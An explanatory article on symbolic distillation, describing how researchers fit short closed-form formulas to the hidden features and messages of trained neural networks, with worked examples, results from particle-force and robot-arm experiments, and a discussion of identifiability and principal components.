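# Fitting closed-form formulas to the features of trained neural networks

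## What it means to turn a network's features into a formula

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or part of one, with short mathematical formulas that reproduce what it computes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, often thousands or millions, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network can predict very well, but nobody can read it. Newton's law of gravitation has only a handful of symbols, and anyone who knows some algebra can see from it how the force changes when the distance doubles. Researchers who distil networks want an equation like that, and they use the network as an intermediate step between the data and the equation.

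Researchers can fit a formula to a network's final outputs, but it is often better to fit one to the intermediate values from which the network computes those outputs.

### Layers, features and the readout

A network computes its output in stages, called layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to produce one number. One common choice of function, the ReLU, turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A feature is a number that the network computes internally from its input, such as the output (or "activation") of one hidden unit, or a fixed combination of several activations.

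Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a first hidden layer of eight units and a second hidden layer of three. The second hidden layer is the last one before the output, so it is the penultimate layer. Its three features h₁, h₂ and h₃ all depend on both inputs, and together they make up the vector h(x). The final layer, or readout, combines them:

y = w·h(x) + b = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + w₃h₃(x) + b

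After training, the weights w and the constant b are the same for every input. Suppose w = (2, −1, 5) and b = 0.5, and the features for the input (2, 3) are 6, 1.5 and 0.2. Then y = 12 − 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 12.

Suppose someone tabulates the three features for a thousand inputs and notices that h₁ is always close to x₁x₂, h₂ is close to x₂/2, and h₃ stays near 0.2. Substituting these into the readout gives y ≈ 2x₁x₂ − 0.5x₂ + 1.5, which has three constants instead of the network's 55.

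Real cases are harder. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, studied networks trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, with hidden layers 2,048 units wide. A table of that size is too large for anyone to spot the formulas by eye, so a computer has to search for them.

### Symbolic regression and expression trees

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as y = ax + c, and the computer finds the best values of a and c. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes symbolic regression as a search for the form of the equation and its parameters at the same time. The search tries out combinations of building blocks (arithmetic operations, functions such as sine, constants, and the input variables).

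Most programs of this kind store each candidate formula as an expression tree. In the tree for x₁ · (x₂ + 3), the top node is the multiplication. One branch leads to the leaf x₁, and the other leads to the addition, which has the leaves x₂ and 3 below it. The tree has five nodes: two operations, two variables and a constant. Storing formulas this way makes it easy to produce new ones from old ones. Changing the top node from multiplication to division gives x₁ / (x₂ + 3), and replacing the leaf 3 in the original tree with another x₁ gives x₁ · (x₂ + x₁).

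The number of nodes also serves as a measure of how complicated a formula is. It is the default in PySR, a widely used open-source program that Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. There, the expression 3.2 + x₁ has size 3. The measure is crude because it depends on how a formula is written. The formula from the last paragraph has five nodes, but it has seven when expanded to x₁x₂ + 3x₁. A sine also counts the same as a plus sign, so PySR lets users set their own weights. Cranmer considers the simplest expression to be the one its user can interpret most easily, which varies by field. A function that is familiar to a particle physicist may baffle someone who works on fluids.

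The search has to trade this complexity against error. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, write the general problem as a minimisation over all formulas f. With a feature hⱼ as the thing to be matched, and one output at a time, it reads:

minimise over f: Σᵢ (hⱼ(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² + λ C(f)

The sum runs over the sampled inputs xᵢ, C(f) is the complexity of f, and λ sets how much extra error to accept for a shorter formula. Many programs return the best formula found at each level of complexity instead of fixing a single λ.

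Finding a formula is hard because there are so many candidates. Ibata and colleagues consider the longest equation in AI Feynman, a standard benchmark of physics equations. Its tree has 40 nodes, and even if the tree's shape is fixed, varying the labels on the nodes gives about 1.4 × 10³² candidates. Symbolic regression in general is also NP-hard, which means that a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems quickly, something computer scientists believe is impossible. The programs therefore rely on heuristics, most often a kind of simulated evolution, and a run that finds no good formula does not prove that none exists.

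### Fidelity and accuracy

When the target of the search is a feature or the network's output, the search fits the formula to numbers that the network produced rather than to the original measurements. The formula's quality then has two separate measures, fidelity and accuracy. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as the extent to which a model imitates the black box it is meant to explain, and accuracy as the extent to which it predicts unseen instances. One measures fidelity by comparing the formula with the network, and accuracy by comparing it with measured or simulated data.

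A formula can match a network perfectly without correctly describing the world. Suppose a network estimates the area of rectangular fields from their two sides, and all the fields in its training data were roughly 10 metres by 10. Near that size, the area x₁x₂ is very close to 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 100. If the network had learned exactly this expression, symbolic regression would easily find it, and the formula would match the network perfectly. For a field of 10 metres by 12, it gives the correct area of 120 square metres. For 12 by 12, it gives 140 instead of 144, and for 4 by 16, it gives 100 instead of 64. Worse, a reader who took the formula for a law of geometry would wrongly conclude that area is calculated by adding the sides rather than multiplying them.

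The same thing happens with real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The scores are R² values. R² is the share of the variation a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Compared with | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network | actual costs | 0.87 |
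| Linear formula fitted to the data | actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | actual costs | 0.67 |

A linear formula for insurance costs would have predicted better if it had been fitted directly to the data instead of to the network. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lay in the parts of its behaviour that the linear formula failed to capture. A fidelity of 0.92 was therefore no assurance that the formula would predict costs well. The experiment used only linear formulas, and symbolic regression can use many more kinds of formula, so one shouldn't expect the gap to be this wide every time.

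How closely a formula matches the network limits how much their accuracy can differ. If, over some set of inputs, the formula differs from the network by a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and the network's error on the data is 0.3, then the formula's error on the data is between 0.2 and 0.4. A formula with high fidelity is therefore about as accurate as the network and makes most of the same mistakes. When a formula does differ from the network, the difference sometimes makes it more accurate. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range. A linear formula matched the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in both, but it predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the richest tenth.

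### The order of the work

Going from a dataset to a single equation takes six steps.

1. Train a network on the data. Its design matters, because some designs keep separate parts of a problem in separate parts of the network. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, make this kind of separable structure the starting point of their method.
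2. Choose the features to fit. They may be the activations of single units or combinations of them.
3. Run the search. This means feeding a sample of inputs through the network, recording the features it computes for each, and running symbolic regression on the resulting table, one feature at a time.
4. Choose a formula for each feature from the list of candidates that the search returns.
5. Reassemble. The chosen formulas take the place of the features, and the readout joins them into one equation. Each formula carries its own small error and the errors accumulate, so Cranmer and colleagues then refit the constants to the original data.
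6. Test the equation, against the network for fidelity and against data for accuracy.

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) automates much of the middle of this list. The software wraps a chosen component of a network, records its inputs and outputs, passes them to PySR, and can then replace the component with the chosen formula.

Some projects need fewer steps. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a small network to merge the probability estimates of 15 language models into one forecast, then sought to find out what merging strategy it had learned. Douven fitted formulas directly to the network's final output, so there were no features to choose and nothing to reassemble. The search looked for formulas that matched the network's forecasts, and Douven still tested them separately afterwards against the actual outcomes.

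### Why the penultimate layer is a natural target

The penultimate layer is an attractive place to look for features, among the many in a network, because only a weighted sum separates it from the output. In the small network above, w₁ is 2, so if the formula for h₁ is off by 0.1 at some input, the output is off by 0.2 there, whatever the values of the other two features. The errors of the three formulas add up, each multiplied by its weight, so we can tell in advance which features need a careful fit and which hardly matter.

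Changing a number in the first hidden layer doesn't have a fixed effect on the output. Each of the layer's eight numbers feeds into all three units of the next layer, where it is combined with the other seven in a sum, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. A shift of 0.1 may therefore change the output at one input and have no effect at another. Kitouni and colleagues say they turned to the penultimate layer because it "maps linearly to the output". They had first examined the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each proton count and neutron count at the network's input. They found striking patterns there, but to work out what the patterns did, they had to distort them and watch how the predictions changed. Even then, they considered their explanation incomplete.

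In a graph neural network, the same reasoning suggests fitting a formula to the messages, which are vectors that the network computes for each pair of connected objects. These are again the terms of a sum, because the network adds up the messages that arrive at each object, much as a physicist adds up the forces on a planet. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) argues that if the messages have as many components as the force, and the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, then each message must be a linear transformation of the true force.

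The penultimate layer has drawbacks too. Nearly all of the network's computation is done by that point, so a feature there can be almost as complicated as the answer itself. The features also aren't unique. Doubling h₁ and halving w₁ leaves every prediction the same, and more generally, one can mix the three features together and undo the mixing in the weights. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single unit to represent something in the world, and a search may fail on the individual units but succeed on some combination of them. Kitouni and colleagues warn that even a network with a simple internal structure may not yield a theory that makes sense to an expert.

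### A short history

Computers searched data for scientific formulas well before anyone used them to find formulas inside neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s, a program named BACON and its successors found simple physical laws in idealised data, as Cranmer recounts. In 2009, Schmidt and Lipson's program, Eureqa, found energy laws and equations of motion directly from measurements of real oscillators and pendulums. It took a few minutes for the simplest device and about 30 hours for a double pendulum. Ten years later, Cranmer and colleagues applied Eureqa to the messages of a graph network trained on simulated bodies and recovered the force law used in the simulation. Their 2020 paper extended the method and applied it to a problem with no known answer, the density of matter around clumps of dark matter. The new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists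 had designed by hand. In 2024, Kitouni and colleagues fitted formulas to penultimate-layer features and combined them into an equation for the binding energy of nuclei. Tan and colleagues released SymTorch in February 2026 as a general package for networks of any design. In August 2026, Ibata and colleagues reported a system that uses the derivatives of a trained network to break a problem into smaller ones before searching for formulas. It recovered all 120 equations of the AI Feynman benchmark from noiseless data, which no earlier method had done.

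## Deciding whether to use a network, and training one that can be fitted

A network adds a step between the data and the formula. Somebody has to design and train it, and its errors carry over into any formula fitted to it. Direct symbolic regression, which runs the search on the original data, avoids both problems, so it is the obvious method to try first on a table with only a few columns. A network is useful because it can split a search that is too large to be practical into several manageable ones.

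### The counting argument

Cranmer and colleagues explain this with an invented example. Each data point is a series of 100 time steps, with five numbers at every step, and the task is to predict a single number z. The true rule takes the first number a and the third number c at each step, computes exp(c) + cos(2a), adds up the results over all 100 steps, and squares the total. Written generally, with xⱼ standing for the five numbers at step j:

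z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

Here g is the calculation at each step and f is the squaring.

Suppose a search needs to go through 10⁹ candidates to find g and another 10⁹ to find f. The data contain only z, so the search can't score a candidate for g without also choosing a candidate for f. It therefore has to try 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs.

Now suppose someone first trains a network with the same shape, using one small network in place of g, a sum, and another small network in place of f. Training adjusts both small networks at once. Recording the inputs and outputs of each one after training gives one table for g and another for f. Two separate searches then need only 2 × 10⁹ candidates in total. At a million candidates per second, that takes about 33 minutes, whereas 10¹⁸ candidates would take about 32,000 years.

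These figures are for a program that tries every formula. Evolutionary programs keep partly right formulas and modify them, so they can succeed with far fewer trials. But this only works if a partly right formula fits better than a wrong one, and a correct g inside an incorrect f may not. Ibata and colleagues describe a similar weakness in most existing programs, where a correct inner structure "earns no credit until its constants have also been found".

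Cranmer and colleagues also tried symbolic regression directly on the data, without a network. They gave Eureqa the properties of every particle in a simulated six-body system with an inverse-square force and searched for a formula for the acceleration of one particle. One of the resulting formulas, for the second particle, fitted the data badly. It contained coordinates of the first, fourth and sixth particles, but no masses and nothing about the second particle itself. Tan and colleagues report that direct symbolic regression failed on their particle data too. The 2020 comparison is slightly unfair to the direct search, because the searches on the network's messages were given the displacements and distances between particles, while the printed formula from the direct search uses raw coordinates. Someone who already suspected a force between pairs could have supplied distances to both searches.

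### When a network does not help

The argument for using a network applies only when there are at least two unknown functions, one inside the other. If the answer is a single short formula in two or three variables, the search for it is the same size with or without a network, and the network only adds error.

There is an exception when data are very scarce but something else is known about the system. Tan and colleagues trained networks on just ten data points from each of three systems: heat spreading in one dimension, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator. During training, they penalised departures from each system's governing differential equation. The trained networks could then produce as many extra points as the search needed, and PySR recovered all three correct solutions.

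The argument also fails if the network does not keep f and g separate. In a plain network that takes all 500 numbers at once, no layer has to compute g. Tan and colleagues warn that such a network may split one function across several components, so that a formula fitted to any one of them describes only part of the relationship. They cite networks that were trained on planetary orbits and made accurate predictions but did not contain Newton's law.

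Even a network's overall output can be hard to fit. *Teaching the Teacher* (Dhar, Fong and Motani, 2025) compared ordinary networks with direct symbolic regression on everyday regression data. On California house prices, the network had an R² of 0.77 and the direct formula only 0.43. But the network's output was also far more jagged, with an average sensitivity to small input changes of 34.9, compared with 0.63 for the formula. Short formulas tend to be smooth, so they approximate such a function poorly.

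Dhar and colleagues therefore added a penalty on steep slopes during training. One version penalises the slopes at the training points, and another limits how steep the network can be anywhere. Over 20 datasets, formulas fitted to the smoothed networks had a higher R² than those fitted to ordinary networks, by 0.053 on average for the first version and 0.036 for the second. The improvement is small, and smoothing makes the network itself less accurate. On the house-price data, a moderate penalty lowered the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.56. The gains are measured against formulas from ordinary networks, so they don't show whether a network was worth using.

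### Finding the split from derivatives

Sometimes the problem does split into parts, but nobody knows where. The derivative method of Ibata and colleagues can then find the split. If a function has the form g(x) + h(y), changing y has no effect on the slope in x, so the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. If it has the form g(x)h(y), a different combination is zero:

F · ∂²F/∂x∂y − ∂F/∂x · ∂F/∂y = 0

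The equation F = μ√(Bx² + By² + Bz²) has four inputs. The product test separates μ from the three B's. The program then finds that, with respect to the B's, the function always rises fastest in the direction (Bx, By, Bz) or its opposite, so it depends on them only through the sum of their squares. Two functions of one variable remain, and both are easy to identify.

Ordinary networks are not accurate enough for these tests. Even when their predictions are good, small wiggles in a function produce large errors in its second derivatives, and errors of about 10% already make the tests unreliable. So Ibata and colleagues had to design a new type of network. On the AI Feynman equations, its mixed derivatives were typically about 1,200 times more accurate than those of ordinary networks, or 370 times when the ordinary networks had an extra round of optimisation.

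### Pair functions and object functions

With interacting objects, physics already suggests how to split the problem, and a graph network follows that split by summing the messages that reach each object:

mᵢⱼ = φ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

aᵢ = ψ(vᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

The vector vᵢ lists the properties of object i, such as its position, velocity, mass and charge. The pair function φ computes the message mᵢⱼ from object j to object i. The object function ψ takes the object's properties and the sum of the messages it receives, and returns the prediction aᵢ. In Newtonian mechanics, φ would be the force between two bodies, and ψ would divide the total force by the mass. Both functions are small neural networks within the larger one, with two hidden layers of 300 units each in the 2020 experiments.

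Every pair of particles shares the same φ, so a single snapshot of eight particles provides 56 examples of it. The search for φ also needs only the properties of two particles, however many the system contains.

Even with this division, nothing in the training requires a message to look like a force. φ can mix up the information across the message's 100 components, as a penultimate layer can, and ψ can then undo the mixing. Researchers therefore restrict the messages during training.

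### Restricting the messages

The most direct restriction is a narrow message layer, or bottleneck. For particles moving in a plane, the message gets two components, because a force in a plane has two. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same approach to find differential equations. Its messages have one or two components, which represent quantities such as the flow between neighbouring points. The narrow layer is meant to filter out noise as well as shrink the search. The drawback is that someone has to choose the width beforehand.

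An L1 penalty avoids this choice. The network starts with 100 message components, and training minimises the prediction error plus 0.01 times the average absolute size of the messages. Shrinking a component by a given amount reduces the penalty equally however small the component already is, so components that contribute little to the predictions shrink almost to nothing. When Cranmer and colleagues applied this to their dark matter data, where the right number of components was unknown, one component kept a standard deviation of about 10⁻² and the other 99 fell below 10⁻⁸. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review of the field, also says that this kind of sparsity constraint is what allows symbolic regression to turn messages into a readable law.

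A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) works by adding noise. For each message component, the network computes a mean μ and a variance σ², and the actual value is a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution. Each component adds a penalty of

½(μ² + σ² − log σ²)

which is lowest when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A component that stays at those values for every input is pure noise and carries no information about the particles. Any component that does carry information has to move away from them, which raises the penalty.

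Tan and colleagues added pruning in 2026. They also start with 100 message components, but at intervals they run 10,240 sample inputs through the pair function and fix the components that vary least at zero. The pruning finishes 65% of the way through training, so the network has time to adjust. They cite not needing to know the system's dimension in advance as an advantage. However, the pruning they describe ends when the message has as many components as the system has dimensions, so an unknown system would still require some rule for when to stop.

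### The particle experiments of 2020

Cranmer and colleagues tested the first three restrictions on simulations whose force laws they knew. Each simulation had four or eight particles, in two or three dimensions, under one of six forces:

- a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles
- a force proportional to 1/r²
- an electric force between charged particles
- a spring with a rest length of 1
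- the same spring with damping
- a discontinuous force that drops to zero when r is less than 2

The networks learned to predict each particle's acceleration from a snapshot of the system. The four versions were a standard network with 100 unrestricted message components, a narrow one with two or three, one with an L1 penalty and one with a KL penalty.

Cranmer and colleagues tested whether the messages represented forces by fitting each of the two or three most important message components as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives the R² of that fit for four of the forces. A tick means that symbolic regression on the messages recovered the correct law.

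| Force | Standard | Narrow | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
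| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The standard network's messages were almost unrelated to the forces, and the search recovered no laws from them. It recovered the right law from the narrow network every time. The L1 penalty did as well as the narrow layer except on charges, where it failed completely. The KL results are erratic, partly because of the search. For the three-dimensional spring, the paper prints a failed formula from Eureqa, but its table of successes, made with PySR, lists the same case as recovered.

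The spring in two dimensions shows what a recovered law looks like. From the network with the L1 penalty, the search returned this formula for the most important message component, where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the two particles:

m₁ ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Apart from the tiny constant and a difference in the last digit, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with rest length 1 exerts a force proportional to r − 1 along the line between the particles, so its x-component is proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and its y-component to Δy(1 − 1/r). The message is therefore 0.60 times the x-component plus 1.36 times the y-component, a mixture that the object function can easily undo. When r is 1, the formula gives almost exactly zero, as it should for a spring at its rest length. The search also recovered the discontinuous force from an L1 network, including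 the cut-off at a distance of 2.

### Energies instead of forces

In a second set of experiments, Cranmer and colleagues replaced forces with energies. Hamiltonian mechanics expresses a system's total energy in terms of its positions and momenta, and the derivatives of that expression determine how everything moves. Their network computes the total energy as a sum of one number for each particle and one for each pair. The message for a pair is therefore a single number, so there is no message width to choose.

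For charged particles, the search on the pair energy gave:

E ≈ 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

The first term has the form of the electric potential energy in the simulation, q₁q₂/r. The others don't depend on where the particles are, so they don't affect the motion, and training can't correct them. This design succeeded on charges where the L1 penalty had failed, even though it predicted accelerations less accurately. Its average error was 55 compared with 52 in two dimensions, and 3.5 compared with 0.94 in three.

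### The repetition of 2026

Tan and colleagues repeated the force experiments with SymTorch, using four particles in two dimensions and four of the forces. They trained on 700,000 snapshots and ran the search on two message components per network, which took about ten minutes on a laptop-class processor. Each cell below gives the network's mean absolute error in predicting accelerations, then how many of the two message components the search matched to the right form of the law.

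| Force | Standard | Narrow | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 18.20 (0) | 19.12 (2) | 18.06 (1) | 39.80 (0) | 19.40 (2) |
| 1/r | 0.26 (1) | 0.25 (2) | 0.32 (2) | 15.40 (0) | 0.28 (2) |
| 1/r² | 24.07 (1) | 25.25 (2) | 21.67 (1) | 57.80 (2) | 23.77 (2) |
| Spring | 0.24 (2) | 0.16 (2) | 0.20 (2) | 7.29 (2) | 0.23 (2) |

The narrow and pruned networks gave the right form in all eight cases, and the standard network in four. Four is more than the standard network got right in 2020, but the scoring is generous, because Tan and colleagues count a formula as correct if it has the right form but contains only Δx or only Δy. For the spring, both formulas from the standard network contained only Δy. The network also predicted motion in the x-direction, so the information for that was presumably in some of the 98 unfitted components.

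The charge data show most clearly why training for accuracy is not enough. The standard network predicted slightly better than the narrow one, with an error of 18.20 compared with 19.12, but the search found the law only in the narrow network's messages. In 2020, the errors on charges in two dimensions were 49 and 50, and again only the narrow network yielded the law. Someone choosing between these networks by prediction error might well have picked the standard one. The R² from the 2020 table would not help with a real problem either, because calculating it requires the true forces.

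A network can also predict poorly and still yield the right formula. The KL network's error on the spring problem was about 30 times the standard network's, but the search still found the right form in both components. Adding noise to the messages makes the predictions worse but can leave the underlying pattern intact.

A correctly recovered formula can still mislead readers about the physics. In the 1/r and 1/r² simulations, the force between two particles is proportional to both masses, but the formulas that Tan and colleagues found omit the receiving particle's mass. They explain that the pair function can compute either forces, which the object function then divides by the receiving particle's mass, or accelerations, in which that mass has already cancelled out. Both give the same predictions. A reader who mistook the accelerations for forces would wrongly conclude that a heavy particle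 is pulled no more strongly than a light one.

### Mass, potential and friction in a robot arm

One way to reduce this kind of ambiguity is to build more physics into the network. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, do this for machines with friction. Their network has separate outputs for inertia, potential energy and friction, and it combines them using the standard equation for the torques at a machine's joints:

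τ = M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + ∇V(q) + D(q, q̇)q̇

Here q is the vector of joint angles, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. M is the mass matrix, which describes the machine's inertia. V is the potential energy, and ∇V is its gradient. The term c, which is derived from M, covers centrifugal and similar effects. The matrix D describes friction, and the network is designed so that friction always removes energy and is zero when nothing moves.

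Seabourne and Cicirello prove that the torque determines each of these parts uniquely, except for a constant added to V. Only M multiplies the acceleration, so how the torque changes with acceleration determines M, and M determines c. When the machine is at rest, c and the friction are both zero, so the remaining torque gives the slope of V. The rest is friction. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the torque for every position, velocity and acceleration, so a network trained on limited, noisy measurements could still divide the torque wrongly among the parts.

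The structured network, trained on 67 minutes of measurements from a six-joint industrial robot arm, predicted the torques in another six minutes of measurements with an R² of 0.888. An unstructured network reached 0.881, so the added structure did not reduce accuracy. A version of the structured network with an unconstrained network for friction reached only 0.744.

Seabourne and Cicirello did extract formulas from the trained network, and they print them in full. They used sparse regression rather than an evolutionary search. They chose a list of possible terms for each part, and the regression fitted a coefficient to every term and repeatedly discarded the terms with small coefficients. For M and V, the terms were products of joint angles, up to two at a time for M and three for V. For friction, each joint had only two possible terms, its velocity and the sign of its velocity. They also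 removed terms that physics rules out, such as any effect of the base's rotation on the potential energy.

With formulas for M and V and the network still used for friction, the R² was 0.884. With formulas for everything, it fell to 0.815. Almost all of the loss in accuracy therefore came from friction, which changes abruptly at low speeds and is hard to capture in two terms. The formulas for M and V are accurate, but they differ from the arm's true expressions, which consist mainly of sines and cosines. Seabourne and Cicirello deliberately used polynomials because they require less computation. The resulting formula for V has 21 terms, and it would be difficult to learn anything about the robot by reading it.

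## Choosing which features to fit, and in which coordinates

Graph networks and the robot-arm network have separate parts for separate jobs, so it is fairly clear where to look for each function. This is much less clear in an ordinary network, whose penultimate layer may contain thousands of units. Whether the search finds a formula short enough to read can depend on which units or combinations of units are fitted, even though this choice doesn't affect the network's predictions.

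### Different features, same output

Suppose a network has two penultimate features, h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂, and the readout y = 2h₁ + 3h₂. A second network computes the mixtures u₁ = h₁ + h₂ and u₂ = h₁ + 2h₂ instead, and its readout simply adds them. The two networks agree for every input. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, for example:

| | First feature | Second feature | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
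| First network | x₁² = 4 | x₂ = 5 | 2h₁ + 3h₂ | 23 |
| Second network | x₁² + x₂ = 9 | x₁² + 2x₂ = 14 | u₁ + u₂ | 23 |

The same trick works with any invertible matrix M, because

w·h = (wᵀM⁻¹)(Mh)

Multiplying the features by M and the readout weights by M⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. In the example, M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the weights change from (2, 3) to (1, 1). All four features are positive whenever x₂ is positive, so ReLU units could produce either pair of features, and the two pairs have the same prediction error.

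The unmixed pair is easier for symbolic regression, because x₁ · x₁ has three nodes and x₂ has one, while the mixtures have five and seven. Formulas of that size are still manageable, but a unit in a wide layer may mix dozens of terms, and then it has no short formula even if the output is a sum of simple pieces. So a failed search on a single unit is weak evidence that the network has learned something complicated. A successful search can also mislead, since x₁² + x₂ fits u₁ perfectly but may not correspond to any quantity in the world. Tan and colleagues had this problem with the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion, whose equations they recovered only in arbitrarily mixed coordinates.

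### How many directions the outputs fix

If the features were always linear mixtures of something simple, one could hope to find the right matrix and undo the mixing. With only one output, they have much more freedom than that. The output y = 2h₁ + 3h₂ stays the same if h₁ rises by 3 and h₂ falls by 2. The network can therefore add 3s to h₁ and subtract 2s from h₂, where s is any function of the inputs at all. Taking s = sin(x₁x₂) gives

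h₁ = x₁² + 3 sin(x₁x₂)

h₂ = x₂ − 2 sin(x₁x₂)

and y is still 2x₁² + 3x₂. A search on h₁ would correctly find the sine, but the sine cancels out and has nothing to do with the answer.

Now suppose the network must also predict a second quantity, z = h₁ − h₂, whose true value is x₁² − x₂. With the sine in the features, z would be wrong by 5 sin(x₁x₂), so training would remove the sine. In general, a readout with k outputs computes k weighted sums, so its output depends on at most k directions of the penultimate layer. The features can vary in the remaining directions without affecting the predictions.

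*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) shows when a network's outputs determine its features up to linear mixing. If two networks with d features each give identical outputs, then Wh = W′h′, where h and h′ are their feature vectors and the square matrices W and W′ contain the weights of d corresponding readouts. If the first network's d readouts are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then W is invertible and h = W⁻¹W′h′. As long as the features vary in all d dimensions, W⁻¹W′ is also invertible, so the two sets of features are linear mixtures of each other. A perfectly trained network therefore recovers the hidden factors up to mixing if the measured quantities are weighted sums of d such factors. To remove the mixing as well, Chen and colleagues have to assume something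 about which factors cause which quantity, which leaves only the order and scale of the factors unknown.

The outputs have to be far from linearly dependent. If the second output were 2.1h₁ + 3h₂, it would be nearly the same as y, and h₁ would be ten times the difference between them. Even if each output were accurate to within 0.01, h₁ could be off by 0.2.

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict up to ten quantities together, including each nucleus's binding energy and charge radius. Even ten readouts can fix only ten directions in a layer of 2,048 units.

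Classifiers and language models are better off in this respect because they have an output for every possible answer. GPT-2, an early language model, chooses among about 50,000 word fragments but has only thousands of features. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives conditions under which such a model's outputs determine its features up to a linear transformation. However, the result requires two models to assign exactly the same probabilities, which real networks never do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that almost equal probabilities are not enough to guarantee this linear relationship.

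Their proof starts from a classifier that places each class in its own cluster of feature values and confidently assigns each input to one of them. They then rearrange the clusters and change the readout to match. Both versions give nearly all the probability to the same class, so their outputs barely differ, and making the classifiers more confident makes the difference arbitrarily small. Yet for some rearrangements, no matrix turns the old features into the new ones. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar features in real classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar features. Formulas fitted to one classifier's features therefore may not match those fitted to a retrained copy's, even after correcting for linear mixing.

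### Principal components as targets

The usual choice of coordinates is principal components. To find them, one feeds a sample of inputs through the network, records the features and subtracts each feature's average. The first principal component is the direction along which the recorded points spread out most. The second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. An input's position along one of these directions is a weighted sum of features, so it is itself a feature, and one can search for a formula that fits it. A layer with thousands of units often has only a few components that vary much, which reduces the number of searches.

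A component can vary a lot but barely affect the output. Suppose the first component has a standard deviation of 10 and a readout weight of 0.01, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and a readout weight of 5. The first moves the output by about 0.1 and the second by about 5, so fitting only the component with the highest variance would miss the one that matters more. In the penultimate layer this mistake is easy to avoid, since multiplying each component's standard deviation by its readout weight gives its effect on the output. Earlier layers have no such weight, because the remaining layers are not linear.

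Kitouni and colleagues use a test that works in any layer:

1. Convert the layer's activations into principal components.
2. Keep the first k components for each input and set the rest to zero.
3. Convert the result back into activations and send them through the rest of the network.
4. Measure the prediction error, then repeat with a different k.

A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's performance on binding energies. In the example with two components, keeping only the first would leave an error of about 5, and adding the second would remove it. So a late drop in the error is a sign that a component with little variance matters.

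The test shows how many components to fit, but not whether any one of them means something by itself. Mixing the first k components with one another keeps the same information, so the error stays the same. The components also depend on arbitrary details of the network. Doubling a unit and halving its readout weight changes no prediction, but it quadruples the unit's variance and can change the components' directions. And since principal components are always uncorrelated over the sample, at least one has to be a mixture if the real quantities rise and fall together, as people's height and weight do.

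Kitouni and colleagues discuss another danger, phantom oscillations. Principal component analysis can produce sine waves from smooth or noisy data that contain no oscillation. This is a particular problem for symbolic regression, which can easily fit a sine and return a neat formula for an artefact. The typical warning sign is a series of components, each with its own frequency, in which the lower-frequency components explain more of the variance. Kitouni and colleagues argue that the patterns in their nuclear networks are too distinctive to be artefacts of this kind.

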